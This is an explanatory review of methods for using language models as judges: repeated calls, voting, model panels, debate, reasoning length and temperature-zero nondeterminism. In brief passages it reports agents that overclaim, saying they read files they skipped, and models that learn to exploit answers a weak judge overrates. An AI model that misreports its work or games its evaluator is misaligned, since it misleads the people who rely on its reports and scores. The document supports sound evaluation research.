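In an extreme case, a judge might always give the same verdict on 75 of 100 items and give its more common verdict with probability p = 0.55 on the other 25. With one call per item, about 11 verdicts will differ from the judge's more common verdict for that item. Taking the majority of five calls per item reduces that number only to about 10, while raising the total from 100 calls to 500.

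On the hard items, the split in votes is more useful than the majority verdict. An evaluator who sees six votes against five can record a tie or ask a human to look at the item, which a single call would give them no reason to do.

### Steadier judges have less to gain

Some newer and larger judges vary much less than the two in the Coin Flip study. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges from Google and Anthropic ten times each at temperature zero on three public benchmarks. Ayyagari's flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that disagree. When flips are rare, this measure is nearly twice Yagubyan's. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the flip rate was 4.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate ranged from 5 to 10 percent across benchmarks.

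The instability was again concentrated in a few items. On the items where Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at all, about 40 percent of pairs of runs disagreed. But the set of top-ranked models was the same in all ten of its runs, because a ranking already averages over hundreds of items. With the noisier Sonnet judges, the top three or top five differed in about half of the pairs of runs.

Verdicts were even steadier in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), which used Claude Opus 4.8 to decide whether agents that had skipped some of their assigned files admitted it, didn't mention it or claimed to have read everything. The researchers sent the judge each of 774 cases eight times. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1 percent of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7 percent of the time. Most disagreements were about whether a report was merely misleading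 or made an explicit false claim. Resampling moved the study's main rates by less than one percentage point, so one call per case would have led to the same conclusions.

### What pooling adds to accuracy, and what it costs

The largest reported gains come from *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), by Lail and Markham of the vendor Composo AI. They used 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges that gives each question one correct answer and three worse ones. The judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, and the answer with the highest average score won.

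The table shows how often the correct answer won. Costs are relative to scoring each answer once with GPT-5.4.

| Judge | 1 call | 3 calls | 5 calls | 8 calls | Cost of 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% | 5.0× |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% | 1.2× |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% | 0.4× |

Lail and Markham requested eight scores together, which cost only five times as much as one because they paid for the prompt once. The scores count as repeated independent calls here because none depended on another. Smaller models gained the most from the extra scores. Pooling eight scores from GPT-5.4 mini was more accurate than using one from GPT-5.4 and cost only a fifth more.

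Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the best result, reaching 84.8 percent with eight calls. Adding a one-sentence description of what matters in each category, such as valid reasoning in maths, to the prompt raised this to 85.8 percent at 1.3 times the baseline cost. The same sentence improved a single GPT-5.4 call from 71.7 to 74.7 percent at almost no extra cost.

Much of the gain from eight calls may come from breaking ties. Whole-number scores often tie, and Lail and Markham counted every tie as an error. For GPT-5.4, ties fell from 20.4 percent of examples with one call to 4.5 percent with eight. If these were all ties for first place, the share of examples with a clear but wrong winner rose from 7.9 to 14.0 percent. If every tie was also between the correct answer and one other, and the evaluator broke it with a coin toss, one call would be right about 82 percent of the time and eight calls about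 84 percent. The advantage of eight calls would then shrink from 9.8 points to about 2. That is the most favourable assumption for the single call, and the real advantage is probably between 2 and 9.8 points.

Variation among repeated scores was also a weak guide to which verdicts were wrong. When a wrong verdict was paired with a right one, the wrong verdict's scores varied more about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Lail and Markham had switched off the models' extended reasoning, and they note that reasoning alone might reduce the noise in a single call.

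Studies that pool yes-or-no verdicts or labels avoid most of the problem with ties, and their results are mixed. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, had judges decide whether research reports and coding agents' transcripts met individual criteria, and compared the verdicts with human labels. Voting improved accuracy, more for coding than for research, and most of the gain came within three to five votes. *Rating Roulette* (2025) likewise reports that the majority of three runs was more accurate than the expected accuracy of a single run, and that turning sampling off reduced accuracy. Fixed randomness could plausibly explain that loss, but Lail and Markham found no such loss for single calls to GPT-5.4.

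*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found almost no benefit from voting on a related task, in which four models made decisions about legal documents. Taking a vote over three identical requests tripled the cost and changed the models' accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points.

### Errors that repetition cannot remove

Voting over repeated calls moves the result towards the judge's most common verdict, so it helps on items the judge usually gets right and hurts on items it usually gets wrong. If a judge is right about an item 30 percent of the time, the majority of three calls is right 22 percent of the time, and the majority of 11 calls is right only 8 percent.

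Across a whole benchmark, this makes the votes behave as if they were correlated, even though the calls are independent. Let q be the judge's chance of being right on a particular item, and p the average of q over all items. Two calls on the same item share the same q, so they tend to be right together on easy items and wrong together on items that mislead the judge. The correlation between their errors is

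ρ = Var(q) / (p(1 − p))

If q is the same for every item, ρ is 0 and the majority-vote formula applies to the whole benchmark. If the judge is always right on some items and always wrong on the rest, ρ is 1 and voting doesn't change the judge's accuracy.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* estimates ρ for judges that voted repeatedly at temperature 0.7 on LLMBar, a benchmark of deliberately misleading pairs. The estimated ρ was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right on 46.3 percent of pairs with one vote, 47.5 with three and 48.2 with five. Predictions of the vote's accuracy were typically off by 7.8 percentage points when they assumed ρ = 0 and by 0.8 when they used the estimated ρ.

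A judge that is wrong in the same way each time is often biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that a judge can agree with itself almost perfectly between runs and still have severe position bias. Repeating an identical prompt doesn't reduce this bias, but shuffling the answers between calls makes its effect vary, so a vote can average it out. Shuffling doesn't reduce a preference for long answers, because that preference doesn't depend on the order of the answers.

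### What a panel of different models adds

A panel can cancel errors that are peculiar to one model. It can't cancel errors that its members share, and recent studies have found that they share many. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this with a formula from survey statistics:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ̄)

where n is the number of judges, ρ̄ is the average correlation between their errors, and n_eff is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information. Kohli's panel had nine models from seven families. They labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and 100 people had labelled each pair. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth only 2.2 independent ones. However many similar judges joined, the total could not exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

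Unanimous verdicts were weaker evidence than they appeared. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong label.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which they made by giving five small open models two different prompts each. Stronger judges were more accurate but shared more of their errors. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, the correlation was 0.56. Applying the formula to five votes in each case allows a rough comparison with repeated calls, though the studies used different tasks:

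| Source of the votes | Correlation of errors | What five votes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| One Qwen3 model, repeated | 0.94–0.97 | 1.0 |
| One MiniMax model, repeated | 0.66–0.71 | 1.3–1.4 |
| Three leading models, in Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.5 |
| Models from seven families, in Kohli | 0.39 | 2.0 |
| Small open models, in Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 2.7 |

By this measure, different models usually add more than repeats of one model. But Hossain and colleagues warn that n_eff doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. On 400 pairs from RewardBench 2, the vote of the three leading models was right 93.3 percent of the time. Adding three Gemini models and five small open ones raised n_eff from 1.4 to 3.8 but lowered accuracy to 91.5 percent. On 300 pairs about safety, the larger panel's vote was right 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 68.0 percent for the vote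 of the three leading models, which averaged 71 percent individually.

How much leading models' errors overlap also seems to depend on the task. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16 percent on research reports and 21 percent on coding transcripts. A panel should help more on those tasks than in the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues.

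Whether a panel looks worthwhile depends partly on which single judge it replaces. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0 percent of the sentence pairs, compared with 67.5 percent for its average member and 71.8 percent for its best. On two other sets of language questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli argues that these results are compatible with the favourable ones in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, because that study compared its panel with an average judge. An evaluator needs labelled examples to find out which judge is best, so without them the average member is the fairer comparison.

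*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) illustrates the risk of choosing a poor judge. It takes 23 pairs of AI systems where human voters clearly preferred one, and measures how many verdicts on different items a judge needed to reproduce that preference reliably. Claude Haiku 4.5 needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs and failed on one. Claude Opus 5.5 failed on eight, however many verdicts it gave. A majority vote of five judges failed on three, so the panel was worse than the best judge but much safer than relying on Opus 5.5.

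## The case for letting the judge reason at length or confer with others

Voting over repeated calls can't correct the verdict on an item that the judge usually gets wrong. Supporters of deliberation want to change the judge's usual answer. Some items need to be worked through step by step, and a judge that answers at once can easily miss an error in the ninth line of a proof. A critic who challenges a mistaken first impression may also raise a point that every independent vote overlooked.

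A judge can reason at length before its verdict within a single call, but conferring with other judges takes a chain of calls. Evidence that written reasoning helps therefore doesn't show that conferring helps.

### Evaluation steps in G-Eval

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, brought chain-of-thought prompting to grading. In this technique a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Their method works as follows:

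1. A person writes a short description of the task and defines a criterion, such as the coherence of a news summary on a scale of 1 to 5.
2. The model turns this into a list of evaluation steps. For coherence, it wrote that the judge should find the article's main topic and key points, check that the summary presents them in a logical order, and then assign a score.
3. The steps go into the judge's prompt together with the article and the summary. The prompt ends with a form that asks for the score only.
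4. The final score is an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the model gives each one: score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ.

If the model gives a probability of 0.1 to a score of 2, 0.6 to 3 and 0.3 to 4, G-Eval's final score is the weighted average, 3.2. This reduces ties. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so G-Eval sampled 20 scores at temperature 1 and used their frequencies instead. The GPT-4 version therefore also pools repeated verdicts.

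On a benchmark of news summaries with human ratings, G-Eval with GPT-4 reached an average rank correlation of 0.514 with the ratings, compared with 0.474 for the best earlier metric. Without the evaluation steps, the correlation was 0.500, so the steps contributed little. The model wrote them once for each criterion, and the evaluation form left no room for comments on individual summaries. The steps are therefore closer to a more detailed rubric than to reasoning about a particular summary.

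### Discussion among roles in ChatEval

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ChatEval*, modelled their system on human evaluation, where several annotators often work together because one person's view can be biased or unstable. Each agent in ChatEval is a copy of the same model with a different role description, such as critic or scientist. The researchers tried three ways of taking turns:

- One by one: the agents speak in a fixed order, and each sees everything the others have said.
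- Simultaneous talk: all the agents reply at once in each round, so the speaking order has no effect.
- Simultaneous talk with a summariser: an additional model condenses each round and passes the summary to every agent.

The prompts don't require the agents to agree. At the end, a program takes a majority vote of their preferences or averages their scores. In one example, three agents compared two lists of tips for dealing with stress. The first agent preferred the more detailed list, the second asked whether brevity might suit some readers better, and the third called the lists equally valuable. The final verdict was a tie, which matched the human label.

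The main test used 80 open-ended questions, each with answers from two chatbots. Accuracy rose from 53.8 to 60.0 percent with ChatGPT and from 61.3 to 63.8 percent with GPT-4 when two agents took two turns each. Those gains amount to five and two more correct verdicts, respectively. The three human annotators, measured against their own majority verdict, scored between 68.8 and 76.3 percent.

The agents' roles mattered more than how long they talked. When both ChatGPT agents had the same role description, accuracy fell back to 53.8 percent, and extra turns brought no clear improvement. Chan and colleagues suspected that the growing transcript made the task harder. Accuracy reached only 55 percent in both formats where the agents talked simultaneously.

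ChatEval was an influential early demonstration, but its baseline was a single agent. It did not test independent judges who were given the same role descriptions and voted without discussion, so its gains could come from looking at the answers from several angles rather than from exchanging arguments.

### Meta-judges that select or rewrite

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of meta-judge, one called "Select", which picks one of the existing judgments, and one called "Conclude", which writes its own.

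They measured how often a verdict stayed the same after a change designed to trigger a bias, such as swapping the answers or adding a claim that most people prefer one of them. Select mode was about as biased as a single judge, while Conclude mode was less biased. They also tested a debate in which a critic challenges a judge, which can then keep or revise its verdict. Bias increased after the first exchange.

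Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, used meta-judges to filter an LLM's judgments. GPT-4o-mini first judged 350 difficult pairs of answers from JudgeBench. Two models then scored each judgment on seven criteria, including accuracy and logical soundness, and only judgments that scored above 4.5 out of 5 were kept. They measured precision, the share of kept judgments that were correct.

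| How the judgments were filtered | Precision |
|---|---|
| No filter | 61.7% |
| The original judge reviews its own judgments | 68.9% |
| Two models discuss, then vote | 72.6% |
| Two models score independently, then average | 75.6% |
| Two models score independently, then vote | 77.3% |

Discussion among the agents cost twice as much as independent scoring and gave worse results. Adding an agent to summarise the discussion lowered precision further, to 65.4 percent. Li, Mohamud and colleagues suggest that the agents' opinions converged during discussion, which removed the diversity needed to judge hard items.

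Precision overstates how well all of these filters perform, because it ignores the items they discard, which never get a verdict. Voting is also stricter than averaging, since a majority of two models requires both. But the same kind of vote followed the discussion, so comparing votes with and without discussion is fair.

### A test of consistency without human labels

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) compared several forms of deliberation on one test of consistency, called SAGE. The test has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they are much closer in quality.

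Let yᵢⱼ be 1 if the judge prefers answer i when it comes first and answer j comes second, −1 if it prefers j, and 0 for a tie. A consistent judge reverses the sign when the answers trade places. The first metric, Intra-Pair Instability (IPI), is the share of pairs for which it doesn't:

IPI = (number of pairs with yᵢⱼ ≠ −yⱼᵢ) / 15

The second metric, Weak Total Order Violation (TOV), is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. It is meant to detect circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

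The two metrics overlap heavily. Every pair that fails the swap test adds at least one change to the TOV, because no ranking can match both verdicts on that pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 25 percent of the hard pairs, or 3.75 per question, and its average TOV was 4.08, so circular preferences added little inconsistency beyond what came from swapping the answers.

According to the study's summary, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. The detailed results support this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose IPI rose from 0.072 on the easy version to 0.250 on the hard one. GPT-5-Chat did considerably worse, with its IPI rising from 0.143 to 0.436. Human annotators scored 0.145 and 0.332, but different people judged the two orders, so their figures include disagreement between people.

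A judge that always prefers the longer answer would get a perfect zero on both metrics. But across the thirteen models tested, the less consistent judges tended to make more errors on questions with known labels (rank correlation of almost 0.9).

Feng and colleagues then compared groups of judges with single judges. The table shows IPI, where lower is better. Each panel is compared with its best member.

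| Group | Easy, single judge | Easy, group | Hard, single judge | Hard, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three stronger models | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0.250 | 0.245 |
| Panel of three weaker models | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.415 | 0.400 |
| ChatEval debate with Qwen3-4B | 0.129 | 0.334 | 0.386 | 0.651 |
| ChatEval debate with Qwen3-30B | 0.180 | 0.261 | 0.649 | 0.518 |

The panels, whose members never confer, were slightly more consistent than their best member. Debate made the judge less consistent in three of four cases. The exception was Qwen3-30B on the hard version, but its starting score looks odd because the same model had an IPI of 0.413 in the study's main results. Compared with that figure, debate made it worse too. Debate still did worse than the single judge when it used one round instead of two, changed a role or let the agents speak simultaneously.

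Reasoning did better than debate. The open model gpt-oss-120b became somewhat more consistent as the researchers raised its reasoning setting from low to high. Most judges became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without explaining it. On the hard version, Qwen3-30B's inconsistency rose by 52 percent, though some of the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved.

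The researchers attribute the inconsistency mainly to "situational preference", meaning that a judge applies different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. To test this, they had the judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair. IPI fell by 16.1 percent and TOV by 11.0 percent. This method adds one call per question and involves no discussion of verdicts. The result also supports part of the case for single-call judging, that a fixed standard keeps verdicts steady.

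### Whether reasoning narrows the range of scores

A judge's explanation can make its score look more certain. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured the probability that four judge models assigned to each possible score, with and without a brief explanation first. The explanation always narrowed the distribution. When GPT-4o scored single answers from RewardBench, the standard deviation, on a 0-to-1 scale, was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one.

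This doesn't mean that explanations make the judge more repeatable. If S is the score and R is the text of the reasoning, the total variance has two parts:

Var(S) = E[Var(S | R)] + Var(E[S | R])

The first part is the spread in scores that remains once the reasoning is fixed, and the second is how much the average score varies from one piece of reasoning to another. Wang and colleagues generated one explanation per prompt, always choosing the most likely next token, so their result concerns only the first part. If half of a judge's explanations always lead to a score of 3 and the other half always lead to a 7, the first part is zero, but two new calls will still disagree half the time.

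The narrowing often hurt accuracy, because a judge's uncertainty is useful information. If a judge splits its probability between 7 and 8 for one answer and puts nearly all of it on 7 for another, it slightly prefers the first. That preference disappears if an explanation pushes both scores to 7. Wang and colleagues preserved such differences by using the probability-weighted average. With that method, judges that assigned scores were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72.7 to 79.3 percent when it scored answers one at a time and skipped the explanation. GPT-4o's rose only from 87.4 to 88.0 percent.

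Small models did worse at directly picking the better of two answers when they didn't explain their choice. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, fell from 74.2 to 68.6 percent. Wang and colleagues think that comparing two answers in one prompt demands more of a model, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the loss of information it causes.

### When longer reasoning helps

The explanations in that study were short. Reasoning models, which are trained on problems with checkable answers, can write thousands of tokens before giving a verdict. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 models of three sizes with their reasoning mode on and off, which isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing different models. Reasoning improved accuracy most in maths and coding. The gains on safety and knowledge questions were small and sometimes negative.

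Their case studies suggest that reasoning helps when the judge has to verify intermediate steps, adds little when the better answer is obvious, and does harm when the judge widens the question and starts weighing irrelevant considerations. They recommend deciding for each item whether the judge should reason, and they trained a program to do so within a fixed budget.

The effect of longer reasoning also varies between models on the same kind of task. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade 200 proofs at its default setting and again at high effort. The reasoning grew from about 2,400 to 10,400 tokens and the cost from $7.07 to $28.61, but agreement with the reference grades on which proofs should pass stayed at 84 percent. Ten decisions changed, five for the better and five for the worse. Without repeated runs at each setting,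 we can't tell whether the extra reasoning caused those changes or they would have happened anyway. GPT-OSS-120B did improve, from 72 percent agreement at minimal effort to 84 percent at maximum effort.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge designs and found that reasoning effort affected neither accuracy nor leniency. The judges averaged 96.5 percent accuracy, so there was little room for improvement. Prompt wording had a much larger effect on leniency, which fell from 81.3 percent with the basic prompt to 52.4 percent with the most detailed one.

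More reasoning may matter most when another model trains on the verdicts, since that model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), judges that learned from longer reasoning agreed more closely with a stronger reference judge. Models trained against a low-effort judge quickly earned high scores from it, partly by finding answers that it overrated.

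A pipeline with more stages often uses more reasoning too, so it is hard to tell which of the two caused an improvement. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) separated them in a study of AI-written clinical notes. A two-stage pipeline that checked a list of facts outperformed judges that did everything in one prompt, but it had also used more reasoning. The researchers ran the pipeline again with reasoning turned off and found that the gain did not come from reasoning effort.

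Reasoning helped with finer distinctions. In a small pilot, a checker without reasoning marked 147 facts as fully present, 3 as absent and none as partly present. With medium reasoning effort, it began to mark some facts as partly present. The extra stage and the extra reasoning each helped, and neither required the judges to argue about a verdict.

### Debate against voting at equal cost

Debate combines several opinions with an exchange of arguments, and either could improve a result. To separate the two, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, took a majority vote among five agents before any debate and compared it with the vote afterwards. They used seven benchmarks, mostly of questions with known answers. The table gives the average accuracy, and for debate it shows the best of nine setups.

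| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best debate among five agents | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote among five agents without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote won with five calls per question, whereas two rounds of debate in which every agent reads all the others' answers take fifteen. One of the seven benchmarks, HH-RLHF, resembles judging, because the agents label which of two replies people prefer. On that benchmark, the same kind of debate scored slightly higher than the vote, with 50 to 51 percent against 49 for Qwen and 52 to 53 percent against 50 for Llama. All of these scores are close to what guessing would achieve if the two labels are equally common.

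Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why debate adds so little. Each agent has a set of weights α, one for each possible answer, and gives an answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. In each round, the agent sees the others' answers and its own, and adds one to the weight of an answer every time it appears. If the correct answer has weight α₁, the total weight is A, and c of the N answers the agent sees are correct, its new probability of being correct is

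p′ = (α₁ + c) / (A + N)

The old probability was p = α₁/A. If the agents are equally good on average, the expected value of c is Np, so the expected value of p′ is (Ap + Np) / (A + N), which is p again. This makes p a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Individual debates can move towards the truth or away from it, but the average change in p is zero.

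For example, suppose five agents each start with a weight of 6 on the correct answer and 4 on a wrong one. Each is right 60 percent of the time, and a majority vote is right 68.3 percent of the time. If they read one another's answers and update before voting, each is still right 60 percent of the time on average. But a lucky or unlucky first round pulls them all in the same direction, so their errors are correlated. Voting after discussion takes twice as many calls and is right slightly less often, 67.5 percent of the time.

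The theorem depends on the assumption that agents count answers and ignore arguments. Supporters of debate believe that good arguments persuade more often than bad ones. If so, the agents' average accuracy would rise, and the theorem can't rule this out. Choi and colleagues offer evidence that it doesn't happen much, since average accuracy stayed roughly flat over several rounds. When they changed the rules so that agents kept an answer that matched the previous majority, debate improved, but its average remained slightly below that of the simple vote.

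Agents with different roles did somewhat better. On medical questions, a team that included agents playing a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2 percent with debate and 82.4 percent with a vote, though a similar team did better with a vote on maths problems.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared a three-round debate among three small models with a vote over nine independent answers, so both methods used nine calls. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on three benchmarks, but it did not beat the vote on any of them, and on commonsense questions it scored 2.3 points lower than the vote. Debate did correct more errors than it introduced. Teams of different models overturned 63.7 percent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9 percent for teams of identical models, and most corrections came in the first exchange.

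*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate slightly outperformed voting on average when both had the same budget, with many individual gains and losses cancelling out.

Most of this evidence comes from models that answer questions, and judging may differ. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges and found that the best debate was 87.0 percent accurate, compared with 89.6 percent for both the best single judge and the best voting panel. The comparison is not quite fair to debate because the best debate used Qwen3-4B, while the best single judge was Phi-4.

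Voting still discards some correct answers. *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026) studied debates among three different models on six benchmarks. When the models disagreed, the minority was right in about one case in four, and a perfect rule for overturning the majority would have raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. An LLM judge that decided when to overturn the majority did more harm than good. A small statistical classifier trained on features of the debate logs was right in 81.2 percent of the cases where it overturned the majority, but training it requires debates with known answers.

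## Why the same call can give different verdicts, even at temperature zero

Voting over repeated calls helps only if the judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt. Most of this variation comes from sampling, the random choice of each token. Some variation remains at temperature zero, which turns sampling off, because tiny rounding differences on a busy server can also change which token the model picks.

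### How temperature affects the choice of a token

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random from them. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the formula for a judge's possible verdicts:

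p(i) = exp(aᵢ / T) / Σ exp(aⱼ / T)

Here aᵢ is the logit for verdict i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all verdicts. Dividing the logits by a low temperature widens the gaps between them, which concentrates the probability on the verdict with the highest logit.

Suppose a prompt asks for a single letter, and the judge's logits are 2.0 for A and 1.6 for B.

| Temperature | Logits divided by temperature | Probability of A | Probability of B |
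|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 and 1.6 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 10 and 8 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 200 and 160 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

Two fresh calls would disagree 48 percent of the time at temperature 1, 21 percent at 0.2 and practically never at 0.01. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

A is the more likely verdict at every temperature in this example. When the verdict is a single token, lowering the temperature makes the judge return the more likely verdict more often but never changes which verdict is more likely.

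### How one early token can change the verdict

That guarantee no longer holds when the judge writes its reasons first, because each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose a judge starts its rationale with accuracy 40 percent of the time, with clarity 30 percent and with completeness 30 percent. When it starts with accuracy, it detects a small error in B and chooses A nine times out of ten. When it starts with clarity or completeness, it chooses B nine times out of ten.

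At temperature 1, this judge returns A on 42 percent of calls (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) and B on 58 percent. At temperature zero, it always starts with accuracy, the most likely opening, and then always chooses A. The lower temperature makes the judge perfectly repeatable, but it repeats the verdict that is less common at temperature 1. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty's warning about fixed randomness applies to cases like this.

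### What lowering the temperature does in practice

Li, Sleem and colleagues tested six temperatures from 0.01 to 3 on 500 questions, of which 350 came from MT-Bench and had human labels. They used pairwise, pointwise and reference-based prompts, with and without a written explanation, and repeated every call ten times with different random seeds. They measured consistency as the share of successive repeats that gave the same verdict. The table shows the pairwise results on MT-Bench for the two main judges.

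| Judge and prompt | Consistency at 0.01 | At 1 | At 3 | Agreement with humans at 0.01 | At 1 | At 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B, verdict only | 98% | 96% | 84% | 61% | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, explanation first | 94% | 90% | 66% | 59% | 59% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B, verdict only | 100% | 99% | 93% | 59% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B, explanation first | 99% | 96% | 86% | 56% | 56% | 55% |

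Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 1 made the judges less consistent but hardly changed how often they agreed with people. Explanations made both judges less consistent at every temperature. An explanation can narrow the range of scores that follow from it, as Wang and colleagues found, but the explanation itself differs between calls.

Very high temperatures also break the output format. At temperature 3, Qwen3-Next-80B returned no readable verdict in 37 percent of the pairwise calls with explanations.

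Li, Sleem and colleagues recommend low temperatures for reproducible verdicts, and higher ones with several random seeds when the judge needs to reason more deeply. They also suggest using a second model, run at low temperature, to repair the format of the judge's output.

Their results support the advice about reproducibility well. The argument for higher temperatures is weaker because it rests mainly on reading individual replies, in which judges at higher temperatures seemed more thorough and less decisive. They didn't test whether a vote over several high-temperature replies beats a single low-temperature reply.

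The results also cover only open models. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception among them. Its consistency tended to rise with temperature, perhaps because it was close to guessing. GPT-5.4 supplied the reference labels instead of people for the remaining 150 questions, which came from the harder MMLU-Pro benchmark.

### Whether turning sampling off harms accuracy

*Rating Roulette* found lower accuracy with sampling off. It ran three open judges three times each at temperature 0.6 and measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha. Like Cohen's kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it can compare more than two runs. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and researchers commonly want at least 0.8.

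In one of the tasks, SummaC, the judge decides whether a summary is factually consistent with its source. In another, it decides which of two MT-Bench conversations is better. The accuracy figures below are for SummaC and give equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries.

| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | Accuracy of one run | Majority of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
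| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

None of the judges reached 0.8 on either task. Even the most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3 percent of the MT-Bench conversations. Agreement also depended on what the judges assessed. When they rated news summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B were fairly consistent on coherence, but all three judges had low agreement between runs on fluency.

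Turning sampling off lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points compared with an average sampled run, which is no more than the standard deviation between runs. Accuracy fell for all three judges, but that is weak evidence that greedy decoding makes judges less accurate. Greedy decoding was 1.4 to 3.0 points less accurate than the majority vote, mostly because voting itself improves accuracy. The effect of sampling on accuracy was tested only for SummaC.

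Evaluators can't always set the temperature to zero. Anthropic removed the temperature parameter from its Python library in August 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting, as OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* explains. Users on OpenAI's developer forum report in the thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* that OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept it either, though GPT-5.2 does when its reasoning is off.

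### Why temperature zero still varies on a shared server

Greedy decoding would always give the same reply if the logits were identical each time. On a shared server they often aren't, because computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which can change between calls.

A processor that keeps only three significant digits can get two different totals when it adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, each 0.4 is rounded away and the total is 100. If it adds them in pairs, it gets 100 and 0.8, and their sum, 100.8, rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total slightly.

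The order of addition can change with the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. With one request in the batch, much of the graphics processor would be idle, so the software splits the sum between two processing units and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, both units have enough work, so each adds whole rows in order, as a + b + c + d. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, so an evaluator who sends the same prompt twice can get different logits.

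In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identifies varying server load, which changes the batch size, as the main reason identical calls can give different results. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation. Many engineers used to blame parallel processing itself, on the theory that processing units finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) challenged this, arguing that most of a model's individual operations give exactly the same result when repeated on the same batch.

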